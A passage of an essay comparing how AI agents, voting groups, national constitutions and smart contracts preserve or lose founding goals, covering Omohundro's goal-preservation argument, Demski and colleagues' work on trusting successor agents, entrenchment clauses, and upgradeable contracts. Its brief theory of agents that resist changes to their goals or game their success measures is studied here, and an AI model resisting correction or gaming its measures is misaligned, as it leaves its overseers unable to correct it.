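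The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof but, as Stuart Armstrong observed, not to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. In the paper, an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later agent. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they act on the plan they would have committed to before learning what situation they were in.

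Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification, because a plan with the same behaviour and no self-modification does just as well. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in advance, so there is no later decision-maker for it to trust.

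An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, and someone then erases its memory and asks it to choose again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it should press red now, although green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues prove a second theorem for such agents, but only by assuming that such problems never arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

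Successive generations of members can fall into the same trap. If keeping a founding constraint requires sacrifice, and each generation expects the next to drop it, none has much reason to keep it. Founders who entrench a clause also lack trust, as Demski and colleagues define it, because they choose to restrict their successors when they could have left them free to decide.

### Voting rules that a group would keep

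A group has no single utility function to protect. The cooperative's charter may name affordable rents as its purpose, but the 120 voters each judge an amendment by their own goals. Whether it passes depends on how many of them want the change and how many votes it needs.

Barberà and Jackson (2004) asked in *Choosing How to Choose* which voting rules a group would keep. In their model, a voting rule is a number s, and a proposal passes if at least s members vote for it. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative number s′, fewer than s members prefer s′ to s, so no alternative can get enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

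Members choose the rule before they know what proposals will come up, but each member knows how likely he or she is to favour a change. They want the rule that will most often produce decisions they agree with. If all members are equally likely to favour a change, they all prefer majority rule, because each is more likely to be on the larger side when opinions differ. This is true even if each member favours change only one time in a hundred.

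Mixed groups are less settled. Suppose a group has ten members. Four are cautious and each have a 1% chance of favouring a given change, while the other six are keen and each have a 99% chance. The cautious members prefer a quota of eight votes, and the keen members prefer a quota of four. The keen members don't want a lower quota because, when only three people back a change, each keen member is slightly more likely to oppose it than support it.

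Under majority rule, which requires six votes, the six keen members can lower the quota to four. But the four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it to eight. The quota then stays at eight because the keen members are two votes short of lowering it again. Barberà and Jackson find that only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable in this group.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one example with five members, three favour a change half the time, one favours it three times in eight, and one three times in sixteen. If the quota is two, the two more cautious members can raise it to three, and the other three can then lower it back to two. Members also want to move away from every other quota.

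A separate amendment threshold can prevent this. Barberà and Jackson define a constitution as a pair of voting thresholds, s for ordinary decisions and S for changes to s. A constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than S members prefer s′ to s. In the US Senate, for example, s is effectively 60 of 100 votes because of filibusters, and S is 67.

In the model, majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds threshold is not always enough. In a group with five cautious and eleven keen members, a two-thirds amendment threshold requires eleven of the sixteen votes, so the keen members can lower the ordinary quota below a majority on their own. An amendment threshold of twelve votes would prevent this.

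A supermajority requirement is easier to get around if changing it takes fewer votes than meeting it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% that year and passed with 53.4%, which would have been too little to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one. In effect, voters who could not reach two thirds could first lower the threshold and then pass their bonds.

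Barberà and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. Their paper is purely theoretical, though they suggest testing it against votes in the US Senate. It also assumes a fixed group with one vote each, so it does not describe a DAO whose tokens change hands and carry unequal voting power. The model covers only the voting rule, not what members use it to decide. To protect affordable rents, the founders need a threshold higher than the number of future members who will want to remove the clause, and they cannot know that number in advance.

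### Resisting a change because of what comes next

In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters compare two rules as if the one they choose will last. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) consider members who expect further changes in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. Today's decision may give power to other people, who will then make the next decision.

In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy and likes democracy least. The middle class likes democracy best and absolute monarchy least. Both groups would therefore gain from a constitutional monarchy, but it would give the middle class the power to decide, which they would use to introduce democracy. An elite that looks far enough ahead therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

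How far ahead the elite must look to reject reform depends on the payoffs. Suppose that each year of absolute monarchy is worth 6 to the elite, constitutional monarchy 10 and democracy 2. If reform brings one year of constitutional monarchy and then democracy, the elite gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every year after that. It will accept the reform only if it gives each year less than half the weight of the year before.

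Foresight also changes the ten-member example. The keen members like a quota of four best, but they can see that the cautious members would use it to raise the quota to eight. They would do better to lower the quota from six only to five, because the four cautious members would then not have enough votes to raise it. A quota of five fails Barberà and Jackson's test, but it would survive among members who look ahead, because the quota of four that most of them prefer would not last.

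A founding constraint can survive for the same reason. Members of the cooperative might like to admit outside investors but refuse because the investors could later vote to end affordable rents. The group then gives up a change that everyone might have welcomed. Entrenching the most important clause can reduce this loss. If the investors could never change the rent clause, the members could safely admit them.

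### From single agents to organizations

Omohundro's reasoning applies to the members of an organization, because they judge an amendment by what they want at the time. But it protects the founders' purpose only while enough members share it. Suppose all 120 founding members of the cooperative wanted affordable rents. Thirty years later, their heirs and the people who bought in want to sell their flats at market prices, and 84 of them vote to delete the rent clause. The clause is deleted because the cooperative has new voters, even though no individual has changed their goals. The nearest equivalent for a single agent is an outsider replacing its utility function, which Everitt and colleagues left out of their model.

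The hedonistic agent has a closer counterpart in a job-training charity that pays its managers a bonus for every trainee who finds work. If the managers can change the definition of success, they may start counting everyone who attends a course. The trustees would prevent this if they used the realistic agent's method and judged a new definition by how many people will find work once the charity adopts it, rather than by how good the figures will look.

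Modification independence is a poor assumption for organizations because outsiders read their charters and respond to them. A bank may refuse to lend to the cooperative until it drops the limit on rents, while a donor may give money only because the limit is there. Omohundro's exceptional cases involve poverty and threats, which are common for organizations. Even members who are completely loyal to the founders' purpose may vote to weaken it if the alternative is bankruptcy and no affordable flats.

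Loyal members can also preserve a mistake, as a realistic agent does when its designers specify the wrong goal. People have some advantage because they can often distinguish what the founders meant from what they wrote. The six friends who mistyped their withdrawal limit would all agree to correct it. In disputes like the Free Church case, members disagree about which parts of the charter were mistakes.

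The formal guarantee does not apply to groups, because it requires one agent with one utility function. Each person in Barberà and Jackson's group of five has consistent preferences, yet the group would vote to change any rule it had. Researchers have begun to experiment with groups of AI programs, which could come closer to the single-agent case because their designers can give every program the same goal and can keep the same voters indefinitely. If the programs' goals differ, though, whether a founding constraint survives again depends on how they vote and how many votes a change requires.

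## Constitutional clauses that forbid or restrict amendment

Founders who doubt that later members will share their purpose can write a clause that makes the purpose harder to remove. States have the longest record with such clauses. American revolutionaries put them into constitutions starting in 1776, and courts have since had to interpret them. At the end of 2015, about four in five national constitutions had at least one clause that made certain amendments harder than others or banned them.

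### Supermajority, consent and prohibition

The mildest form of entrenchment is requiring a supermajority, a share of votes above one half. Founders can apply this requirement to the whole charter, as the housing cooperative does with its two-thirds rule, or only to selected parts. Maryland's constitution of 1776 let the legislature amend most provisions by passing a bill twice, with an election in between. For provisions about the state's Eastern Shore, two thirds of all members in each chamber also had to agree. A delegate from the Eastern Shore had proposed this exception, which in practice let the region's representatives block changes they disliked.

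A consent requirement protects even a party too small to block a supermajority, because the others can't take away its right unless it agrees. Article V of the US Constitution normally requires two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, to approve an amendment. But it adds that no state "shall be deprived of its equal suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. Wyoming could therefore block an amendment that left it with one senator instead of two, even if the other 49 states approved it.

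Some clauses forbid an amendment no matter how many people vote for it. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, makes "inadmissible" any amendment affecting the division of the country into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or basic principles such as human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let the Nazis abolish the previous constitutional order while appearing to obey it. Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first justice minister, wanted to make sure that no dictator could claim to have set the constitution aside lawfully, though he did not expect the clause to stop another dictatorship. Under Article 146, the Basic Law, including this ban, lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

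A very demanding amendment procedure can amount to a ban on amendment. Suber, in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, imagines a constitution with one article permitting slavery and another protecting freedom of religion. Repealing either would require the approval of 80% of the population. Voters would still abolish slavery, but religious freedom would be practically permanent.

### Two-step repeal

Suppose the cooperative needs 80 of its 120 votes to amend its charter. Clause 2 requires affordable rents, and clause 9 lets members change clause 2 only if nine tenths of them (108) agree. Eighty-four members want to charge market rents, 24 too few to delete clause 2 directly. But they can use a two-step repeal. The nine-tenths rule does not apply to clause 9 itself, so they can delete clause 9 with the ordinary 80 votes. Clause 2 then has no special protection, and the same 84 members can delete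 it later that evening.

Founders can prevent it through self-entrenchment, which here means adding the words "or this clause" to clause 9:

| Proposal backed by 84 members | Clause 9 protects only clause 2 | Clause 9 also protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Delete clause 2 directly | Fails (needs 108) | Fails (needs 108) |
| Delete clause 9 | Passes (needs 80) | Fails (needs 108) |
| Delete clause 2 after deleting clause 9 | Passes (needs 80) | Never comes to a vote |

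The extra words let any 13 members block both steps. Suber notes that drafters of company charters usually protect a supermajority clause with the same supermajority, and Delaware's company law does this automatically.

Constitutional drafters have often been less careful. The Senate clause in Article V does not explicitly forbid its own repeal. Read literally, it would let 38 states approve one amendment deleting it and then another taking a senator from Wyoming. A court might hold that the clause implicitly protects itself, because it would otherwise be of little use. Suber thinks that the wording does not settle the matter and that there are good policy arguments on both sides. Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself either, but most German constitutional lawyers read it as doing so.

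New Mexico's constitution of 1911 has the same gap. One section says that only a special convention may change the main amendment procedure, but nothing protects that section. In 1970 the state's Attorney General advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal it, Suber writes in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. No court had to test this opinion, because attempts to repeal the section in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

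Portugal rewrote an unamendable clause. Its 1976 constitution, adopted after a left-wing revolution, listed at least 15 principles that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the main means of production. Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986, and its politicians found the list too restrictive. In 1989 they used an ordinary constitutional amendment to replace the principle of collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership.

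### Self-entrenchment in *Trethowan*

The best-known test of self-entrenchment took place in New South Wales, an Australian state whose parliament had an unelected upper house, the Legislative Council. In 1929 parliament passed section 7A, which barred it from abolishing the council unless a majority of voters first approved the bill in a referendum. Subsection 6 imposed the same condition on any bill to repeal section 7A. In late 1930 a new government got two bills through both houses without holding a referendum on either, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the council. Members of the council sued to stop ministers from presenting the bills for royal assent.

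The government argued that a parliament has no power "to shackle or control its successors". The council members replied that parliament had validly changed its procedure for making laws of this kind, and that the new procedure was binding until it was used to make another change. Each side said it was defending the powers of parliament. The High Court of Australia ruled for the council members by three votes to two.

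The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, upheld that decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). It relied on a British statute of 1865 that let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions, but only in the "manner and form" required by the law in force at the time. Section 7A was in force when the government introduced its two bills, so parliament had to follow it even to repeal it. Royal assent could not have made either bill valid without a referendum. The Legislative Council survived, and voters rejected a later government's proposal to abolish it in a 1961 referendum.

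The colony's first constitution had also required special majorities for some amendments, but British law expressly allowed the legislature to repeal that requirement, and it did so in 1857.

The ruling in *Trethowan* depended on a higher law that bound the state's parliament. According to Suber, the general rule in Britain and its former colonies is that a parliament can hinder its successors but cannot bind them forever. An unregistered DAO may have no higher law, so a self-entrenching clause in its charter would have to depend on code or on the members' agreement.

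Self-entrenchment sets the vote needed to change a clause but doesn't control who can vote. South Africa's constitution of 1909 included a section against racial discrimination, which parliament could change only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The clause that set this requirement could be changed only by the same vote. When the government tried to repeal the section by simple majorities, the country's highest court struck down the attempt in 1952. The government then packed parliament until it had two thirds. The 84 members of the cooperative could do the same by admitting 240 people who agreed with them, which would give them 324 of 360 votes, exactly nine tenths. To prevent this, the founders would also have to entrench the membership rules.

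A majority may also be able to change a protected rule indirectly. New Mexico's protected procedure allowed the legislature to propose amendments at any regular session. In 1964 the state amended a different part of its constitution to limit the legislature in even-numbered years to a short list of subjects, which did not include constitutional amendments. One Attorney General concluded that this had changed the protected procedure without a convention. His successor disagreed, reasoning that "regular session" had only ever meant sessions in odd-numbered years.

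### Judges who find limits in the text

These clauses all depend on a body, usually a court, with the authority to declare an amendment invalid. India's Supreme Court has used that authority to protect principles that no clause had entrenched. Article 368 of the Indian constitution lets Parliament amend the text by a two-thirds vote in each house, with the agreement of half the states for some provisions, and the original text listed no forbidden subjects. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged the state's land reform laws, and his case became a dispute over how far Parliament could amend the constitution. In 1973 the court held, by seven judges to six, that Parliament could amend any article but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure", mainly because the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy it. The judges differed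 on what the basic structure included, but their lists named principles such as democracy, secularism and the separation of powers.

Parliament tried to overturn the ruling in 1976 by changing the amendment rule. Under the new text, there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend, and courts could not review amendments. The Supreme Court struck down these changes in the Minerva Mills case of 1980, reasoning that a body with a limited power cannot use it to give itself an unlimited one. In effect, the decision prevented Parliament from removing the protection of the basic structure by rewriting the amendment rule.

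*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria 2018) defends such rulings in India, Colombia and Benin against the common criticism that they are undemocratic. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai (2014) supplies a theory for them, arguing that people who amend a constitution hold a lesser power than the people who made it, and that the limits on this power depend on the amendment procedure. A parliament acting alone would therefore have less freedom to amend than one that also had to win a referendum. Lord Davey reasoned similarly about the Free Church when he held that the Barrier Act gave the assembly no new powers. Roznai's theory explains why there are limits, but it gives judges little help in deciding what cannot be amended. A seven-to-six vote suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which judges were sitting.

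### Judges who remove them

Courts that can add limits on amendment can also remove them. Article 239 of the 1982 Honduran constitution barred former presidents from holding the office again, and Article 374 made that ban unamendable. Anyone who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship and go to prison for five to ten years. In 2009 the army helped remove President Manuel Zelaya, who wanted a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he was preparing his own re-election.

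Six years later the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber set the ban aside. Marsteintredet's *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (2015) reports that the court found that punishing people for advocating re-election violated free speech, and that the ban itself conflicted with political rights protected by treaties and other parts of the constitution. The court accepted that the ban had once been a reasonable restriction, but thought Honduran democracy was now stable enough to do without it. The judges first voted 5–0, but one changed his vote later that day, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*.

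The Honduran court reversed the order of a two-step repeal. It first deprived the term limit of effect and then set aside the clause protecting it because, as I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* explains, there was nothing left to protect. Self-entrenchment could not have prevented this, since nobody had amended anything.

Judges who strike down amendments are usually defended as protecting the people's original decision from later politicians. That defence does not obviously fit Honduras, where, as Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) point out in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*, the term limit was part of the original constitution. There was also reason to doubt that the judges were independent. Congress had dismissed four Supreme Court judges in 2012, after the court blocked parts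 of the president's programme, and Marsteintredet writes that people had since assumed the court was beholden to the ruling party. Members of that party brought one of the two cases against the term limit.

### El Salvador and Zimbabwe, 2025 and 2026

El Salvador's 1983 constitution had six provisions against presidential re-election, including one that forbade amending the rules on alternation in the presidency. On 1 May 2021, the Legislative Assembly dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements the same day, without following the constitution's selection procedure. Four months later, the new judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could stand for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024.

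*From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) explains that amendments had needed the approval of two successive legislatures, which gave voters an election in between. The assembly then used this procedure to abolish the two-legislature requirement. The outgoing legislature approved the change in April 2024, and its successor ratified it on 29 January 2025. A single legislature can now amend the constitution with a three-quarters majority, according to JURIST's *El Salvador constitutional amendment sparks international concerns over human rights* (2025). But the new text kept the ban on changing the re-election rules.

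On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's assembly changed the protected rules despite the ban on amending them, voting 57 to 3 to let presidents stand for re-election indefinitely. The whole process took three hours and 47 minutes. *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to 6 years* (Alemán, 2025) reports that the vote also lengthened terms to six years. The assembly had more than enough votes to try repealing the ban first and then changing the rules, but it skipped the first step and left the ban in the text. Olmedo argues that the amendment was therefore unlawful even under the rules that the same government had just rewritten, and that El Salvador no longer has an independent court that could rule it unlawful.

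Under Suber's acceptance model, the amendment could still become valid if the people and their officials accepted it. The evidence of public acceptance is hard to interpret. Around the time of the vote, 67.3% of Salvadorans said they had some or a lot of confidence in the president, but 57.9% thought it at least somewhat likely that criticizing the government would have bad consequences for them.

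Section 328(7) of Zimbabwe's constitution is meant to remove the motive for extending a president's time in office by prohibiting changes to term limits that would benefit the sitting president. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls this a "no-benefit rule" and says that only Liberia and Zimbabwe have used one. Liberia's held for 40 years. In 2026 Zimbabwe's parliament considered a bill to lengthen presidential terms, including President Emmerson Mnangagwa's, from five years to seven. The bill passed both houses with two-thirds majorities, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power* (2026).

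Opponents said section 328(7) was meant to prevent exactly this. Supporters argued, as an opinion piece in Bulawayo24 (2026) did, that the provision in question only sets the length of a term and so is not a term limit. The Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the bill on 17 June (Opinio Juris, *Rewriting Presidential Tenure*, 2026), and Mnangagwa signed it on 7 July. The president can now stay until 2030 instead of 2028, and parliament will choose the next one (Human Rights Watch, *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term*, 2026). The opposition Movement for Democratic Change then asked the court to strike down the new law because the government had not held a referendum (CITE, *MDC challenges Mnangagwa term extension in ConCourt*, 2026).

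*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) observes that reinterpreting a constitution can change it more than a formal amendment does. Founders can leave less room for reinterpretation by defining their terms. If section 328(7) had expressly covered any change that keeps a sitting president in office longer, the supporters' argument would have been much harder to make.

### How often courts intervene, and how long constitutions last

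Outright bans on certain amendments spread slowly until the end of the Second World War, quickly after it, and quickly again after the fall of communism. The oldest ban still in force, in Norway's constitution of 1814, protects the constitution's "spirit". At the end of 2015, 19 of the 57 constitutions in Europe and formerly communist Central Asia contained a general ban on certain amendments.

The political scientist Michael Hein argues that courts rarely use these clauses well. In *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, Hein examined 114 rulings by the highest European courts between 1945 and 2016, 28 of which struck down amendments under an entrenchment clause. Hein judged that only about a third of those 28 protected essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and that most of the others illegitimately restricted democratic self-government.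 *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, Hein's study of a wider set of 153 rulings, again found that courts usually held back and that most of their interventions harmed democracy. Hein explained these findings mainly by how democratic the country was, how political the appointment of judges was, and how fragmented the party system was.

These results depend on Hein's judgement of which rulings helped. They also leave out amendments that politicians never proposed because they expected a court to reject them, so they probably understate the clauses' effect. Even so, they give founders reason to think about who will interpret a clause as well as how to word it.

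Opponents of a protected clause can also replace the whole constitution. In their 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average. They found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, although rules that are too loose bring problems of their own. This is a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that people who cannot change one clause may decide to start again.

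El Salvador had done so before. Its constitution of 1886 made the ban on consecutive presidential terms unamendable. In 1939 the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez brought in a new constitution, which kept the ban but allowed the assembly to extend his time in office "on this one occasion only". In 1944 he had it amended to allow him another term, but his regime collapsed that year and the country restored the constitution of 1886. The unamendable clause had not stopped him from staying in power, but his opponents could still return to it.

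### The objection from later generations

Even if founders could bind their successors, they might have no right to. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that a constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". He thought it was not enough for each generation to be free to repeal what it dislikes, because unequal representation, factions and bribery often stop a majority from repealing a law it no longer wants.

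Madison replied in February 1790 that a constitution with an expiry date would leave a dangerous gap when it expired, and that one under constant revision would never earn people's attachment. He added that the dead leave behind improvements, such as independence, for which the living can fairly owe something in return. Above all, he thought that people tacitly consent to existing laws when they do not repeal them. This is a good defence of a constitution that people can amend, but it works much less well for an unamendable clause, because people who object to the clause have no lawful way to withdraw their consent.

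The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in the 1980s that founding rules limit later generations but also let them do things they otherwise couldn't, as the rules of chess do for players. If people had to decide how to hold elections before each one, they would have little time to decide anything else. The argument is strongest for rules about procedure. It is weaker for a clause such as Portugal's on collective ownership, which settles a question that later voters might reasonably want to answer themselves.

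In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected a comparison that defenders of entrenchment often make between a constitution and Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He argued that Ulysses knew in advance he would be out of his mind, whereas citizens who want to change a constitution have usually just come to a different view about what justice requires. Waldron imagines a woman who has long wavered about religion, decides that she believes, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. If she later asks for the key back, a friend who refuses is taking a side on a question she is still trying to settle, rather than protecting her from madness.

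Jon Elster, the Norwegian theorist who did most to popularize the comparison, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), also came to doubt it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted that constitution-makers often want to bind other people rather than themselves, and that they can be as partisan or impassioned as the majorities they fear. The Eastern Shore delegate in Maryland is a fair example.

In *Constitutional Handcuffs*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert concludes that absolute bans on amendment undermine the popular participation that gives a constitution its meaning. He proposes an alternative that would mark some provisions as fundamental while still allowing people to amend them.

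The objection has less force against most organizations than against states. Nobody chooses the country they are born in, but someone who buys a flat in the cooperative can read the charter first, probably pays less because of the rent clause, and can sell and leave. It would be odd for them to complain that the founders had imposed the clause on them. But Waldron's point still applies when members who all want to honour the purpose disagree about what it requires. If the roof needs replacing and the only way to pay for it is to raise rents, an unamendable clause means that whichever side happens to be closer to the founders' wording wins.

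## Smart contracts that cannot be changed and those that can

An unamendable clause in a constitution works only as long as judges and officials uphold it. Founders who distrust both later members and later judges could try to avoid this dependence by putting their promises into a smart contract that nobody can edit. The computers that maintain a blockchain run a smart contract's code exactly as the developers published it. But many smart contracts include a way to replace their code, and in 2016 the users of Ethereum changed the blockchain to undo a theft from one contract.

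### What deployment fixes

Suppose the housing cooperative keeps its tenants' deposits in a smart contract on Ethereum. Only the tenant who paid a deposit can withdraw it. The developers deploy the program by publishing it on the blockchain, which gives it an address. After that, nobody can edit the code at that address. The data stored there still changes, since the balance rises when a tenant moves in and falls when one leaves.

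A stranger who promises a return on an investment might run away with the money. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argues that if a fixed contract makes the payments instead, investors don't need to trust its author, because they can read the code and see what will happen. Under a fixed contract, the cooperative's tenants likewise would not have to worry about who wins the next committee election.

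A contract with fixed code can still change its behavior if it contains settings that someone can adjust or calls other contracts that someone can replace. The lending service Compound keeps its interest-rate formulas in separate, replaceable contracts, according to Salehi, Clark and Mannan's *Not so immutable* (2022). *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes how the contract behind Tether, a dollar-pegged currency, lets its owner declare it outdated and redirect users' transactions to new code. The owner's power to make these changes is protected because nobody can edit the code that grants it.

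Founders who want a smart contract that cannot be changed have to leave out several features. For its strictest design, *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) requires a contract with no administrator, proxy, upgrade mechanism or instruction to delete itself.

Developers could once delete certain contracts and put different code at the same address. Salehi and colleagues cite a count of 41 contracts upgraded this way between March 2019 and July 2021. In 2024 Ethereum changed its delete instruction so that it almost never removes a contract's code. This closed the loophole, but it also changed how some existing contracts behaved, even though nobody had edited their code.

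### How a proxy contract replaces its code

Most upgradeable contracts rely on a proxy contract, which keeps a fixed address and passes calls to code stored elsewhere. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains the mechanism. For the cooperative's deposits it would work like this:

1. A tenant sends a withdrawal request to the proxy's address.
2. The proxy has no withdrawal code of its own, so it looks up the address of the current code, version A.
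3. The proxy runs version A's code on its own records and its own balance.
4. Version A's code confirms that the tenant paid a deposit, and the proxy pays it back.

To upgrade the contract, a developer deploys version B at a new address, and the administrator then switches the proxy from version A's address to the new one. The administrator is whichever account is recorded as such in the proxy, and anyone who has that account's private key, a secret number that works like a password, can make this change. The next tenant to ask for a withdrawal uses the same address as before, and the proxy still holds the same coins and list of deposits, but version B's code now determines who gets paid.

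Nobody has edited any code, and anyone can still read version A on the blockchain. But if version B lets the treasurer withdraw the deposits, the founders' promise no longer protects the tenants.

The function that performs upgrades serves as the contract's amendment rule. One common design puts it in the proxy, where an upgrade cannot alter it, while another puts it in the replaceable code, so every new version brings its own amendment rule. If a new version leaves the function out, the contract can no longer be upgraded. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024) point out in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* that developers may do this on purpose, but they can also do it by mistake. In *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found 215 cases in which the new code had no upgrade function, though some of these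 may have been deliberate.

### Giving up the administrator's key

If an administrator promises to delete the key, users have to trust that no copy exists. Replacing the administrator's address in the contract with one that nobody controls is more convincing, because anyone can check the change on the blockchain. Programmers call this renouncing ownership. If the cooperative's administrator renounced ownership, the deposit contract would normally stay on its current version permanently.

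Suber doubted that anyone could use up a power to amend the law. Renouncing ownership of a smart contract comes closer to this, because the contract will then reject an upgrade whatever the cooperative's members or officers think.

However, renouncing ownership removes only the powers attached to that one address. Another account may still be able to pause withdrawals or change the settings, and the contract may depend on other contracts that have their own administrators. *An Empirical Study of Protocols in Smart Contracts* (2021) also describes contracts with a temporary lock that let former owners reclaim control after renouncing it. A dishonest token seller could renounce ownership to convince buyers that the price was fixed, then take ownership back and raise the price.

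Renouncing ownership also makes any error in the current version permanent, so the administrator has to be confident about the code as well as the promise. Some projects keep the contract upgradeable and let token holders vote on upgrades.

### How many contracts can change

Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed on Ethereum by September 2022. They classed 14.2% as proxies and found that 32.2% of proxies allow upgrades. That works out to about 4.6% of all contracts. The remaining proxies always pass calls to the same code. Developers often use them because a short proxy is cheaper to deploy than another full copy of the program.

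Other studies measured how often developers use the power to upgrade. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) covered both Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered only proxies whose developers had published the source code.

| Study | Starting point | Upgradeable contracts | Share of these ever upgraded |
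|---|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | 44 million contracts | 3% | 0.34% |
| Li and colleagues | 60.3 million contracts | 91,959 after removing mass-produced copies | About 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Contracts that had run code from several addresses | 830,387 | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 32,186 proxies with published code | Not counted separately | 1.81% of all the proxies |

The rates differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Li and colleagues first found 1.94 million upgradeable contracts, but about 80% of them came from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art that gave each seller a separate proxy. They removed these and other automatically generated contracts. Wang and colleagues considered only contracts that had already run code from more than one address, which excludes many unused contracts. Qasse and colleagues included unused contracts and found upgrades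 by searching for nine standard announcements, so they would have missed upgrades by developers who used a different one.

These averages are a poor guide to the contracts that serious organizations use, because about 90% of the contracts in Qasse and colleagues' data had only one transaction, usually the one that created them. Wang and colleagues found that developers had upgraded more than half of the contracts that followed the most widely used proxy standard. Most of those had fewer than ten upgrades, but a few had nearly a hundred.

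Users may not notice an upgrade. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan and BscScan, the websites where people usually inspect contracts, did not identify 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts as upgraded, and displayed the wrong code in another 319 cases. A tenant could read the cooperative's contract carefully and still not know which rules applied to the deposit.

### Who holds the power to upgrade

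Salehi and colleagues traced the administrators of 7,470 upgradeable proxies in use between September 2020 and July 2021. A single private key controlled 3,558 of them, or 48%. A known type of multi-signature wallet, which requires several keys to approve an action, controlled another 13%. The other 39% were controlled by a voting system or in a way the researchers could not identify.

Almost half of these contracts could therefore each be rewritten with one stolen key. At Bent Finance, an investment service, someone with access to the key installed new code, moved tokens worth about $12 million and then installed a clean version to hide the theft. It is unclear whether this person was an outsider or a member of the team. A multi-signature wallet protects against a single theft only if different people hold the keys, and the blockchain does not show whether they do.

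These figures are about five years old and give a tiny project the same weight as a large one. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 contracts that held the most ether, Ethereum's currency. At least 70 of them, holding about 2.5 million ether in total, were subject to an administrator's key. The same paper estimates that such keys also control about $200 billion in dollar-pegged currencies and other tokenized assets. It identified administrators from events in each contract's public log, such as a transfer of ownership, so it may have included some contracts whose owners had since renounced control.

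A blockchain built on top of Ethereum depends on a bridge, a contract on Ethereum that determines which of the upper blockchain's results count. Salehi and colleagues observe that if someone can upgrade the bridge, every contract on the upper blockchain is in effect upgradeable, even one with no administrator of its own.

### The DAO and the Ethereum hard fork

The people who run a blockchain can also change its rules by agreement. In spring 2016, investors put about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, into The DAO, an investment fund run by votes of its token holders. Under the fund's published terms, its code took priority over any description of that code, so the code was in effect the fund's charter.

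In June an attacker exploited a flaw in how the code kept records during withdrawals and moved about 3.6 million ether out of the fund. *USCSA* (2025) puts the loss at more than $60 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter arguing that the terms permitted the withdrawal because the code had allowed it. This argument was hard to rebut if the terms were read literally, although hardly any investor could have meant to agree to such a withdrawal.

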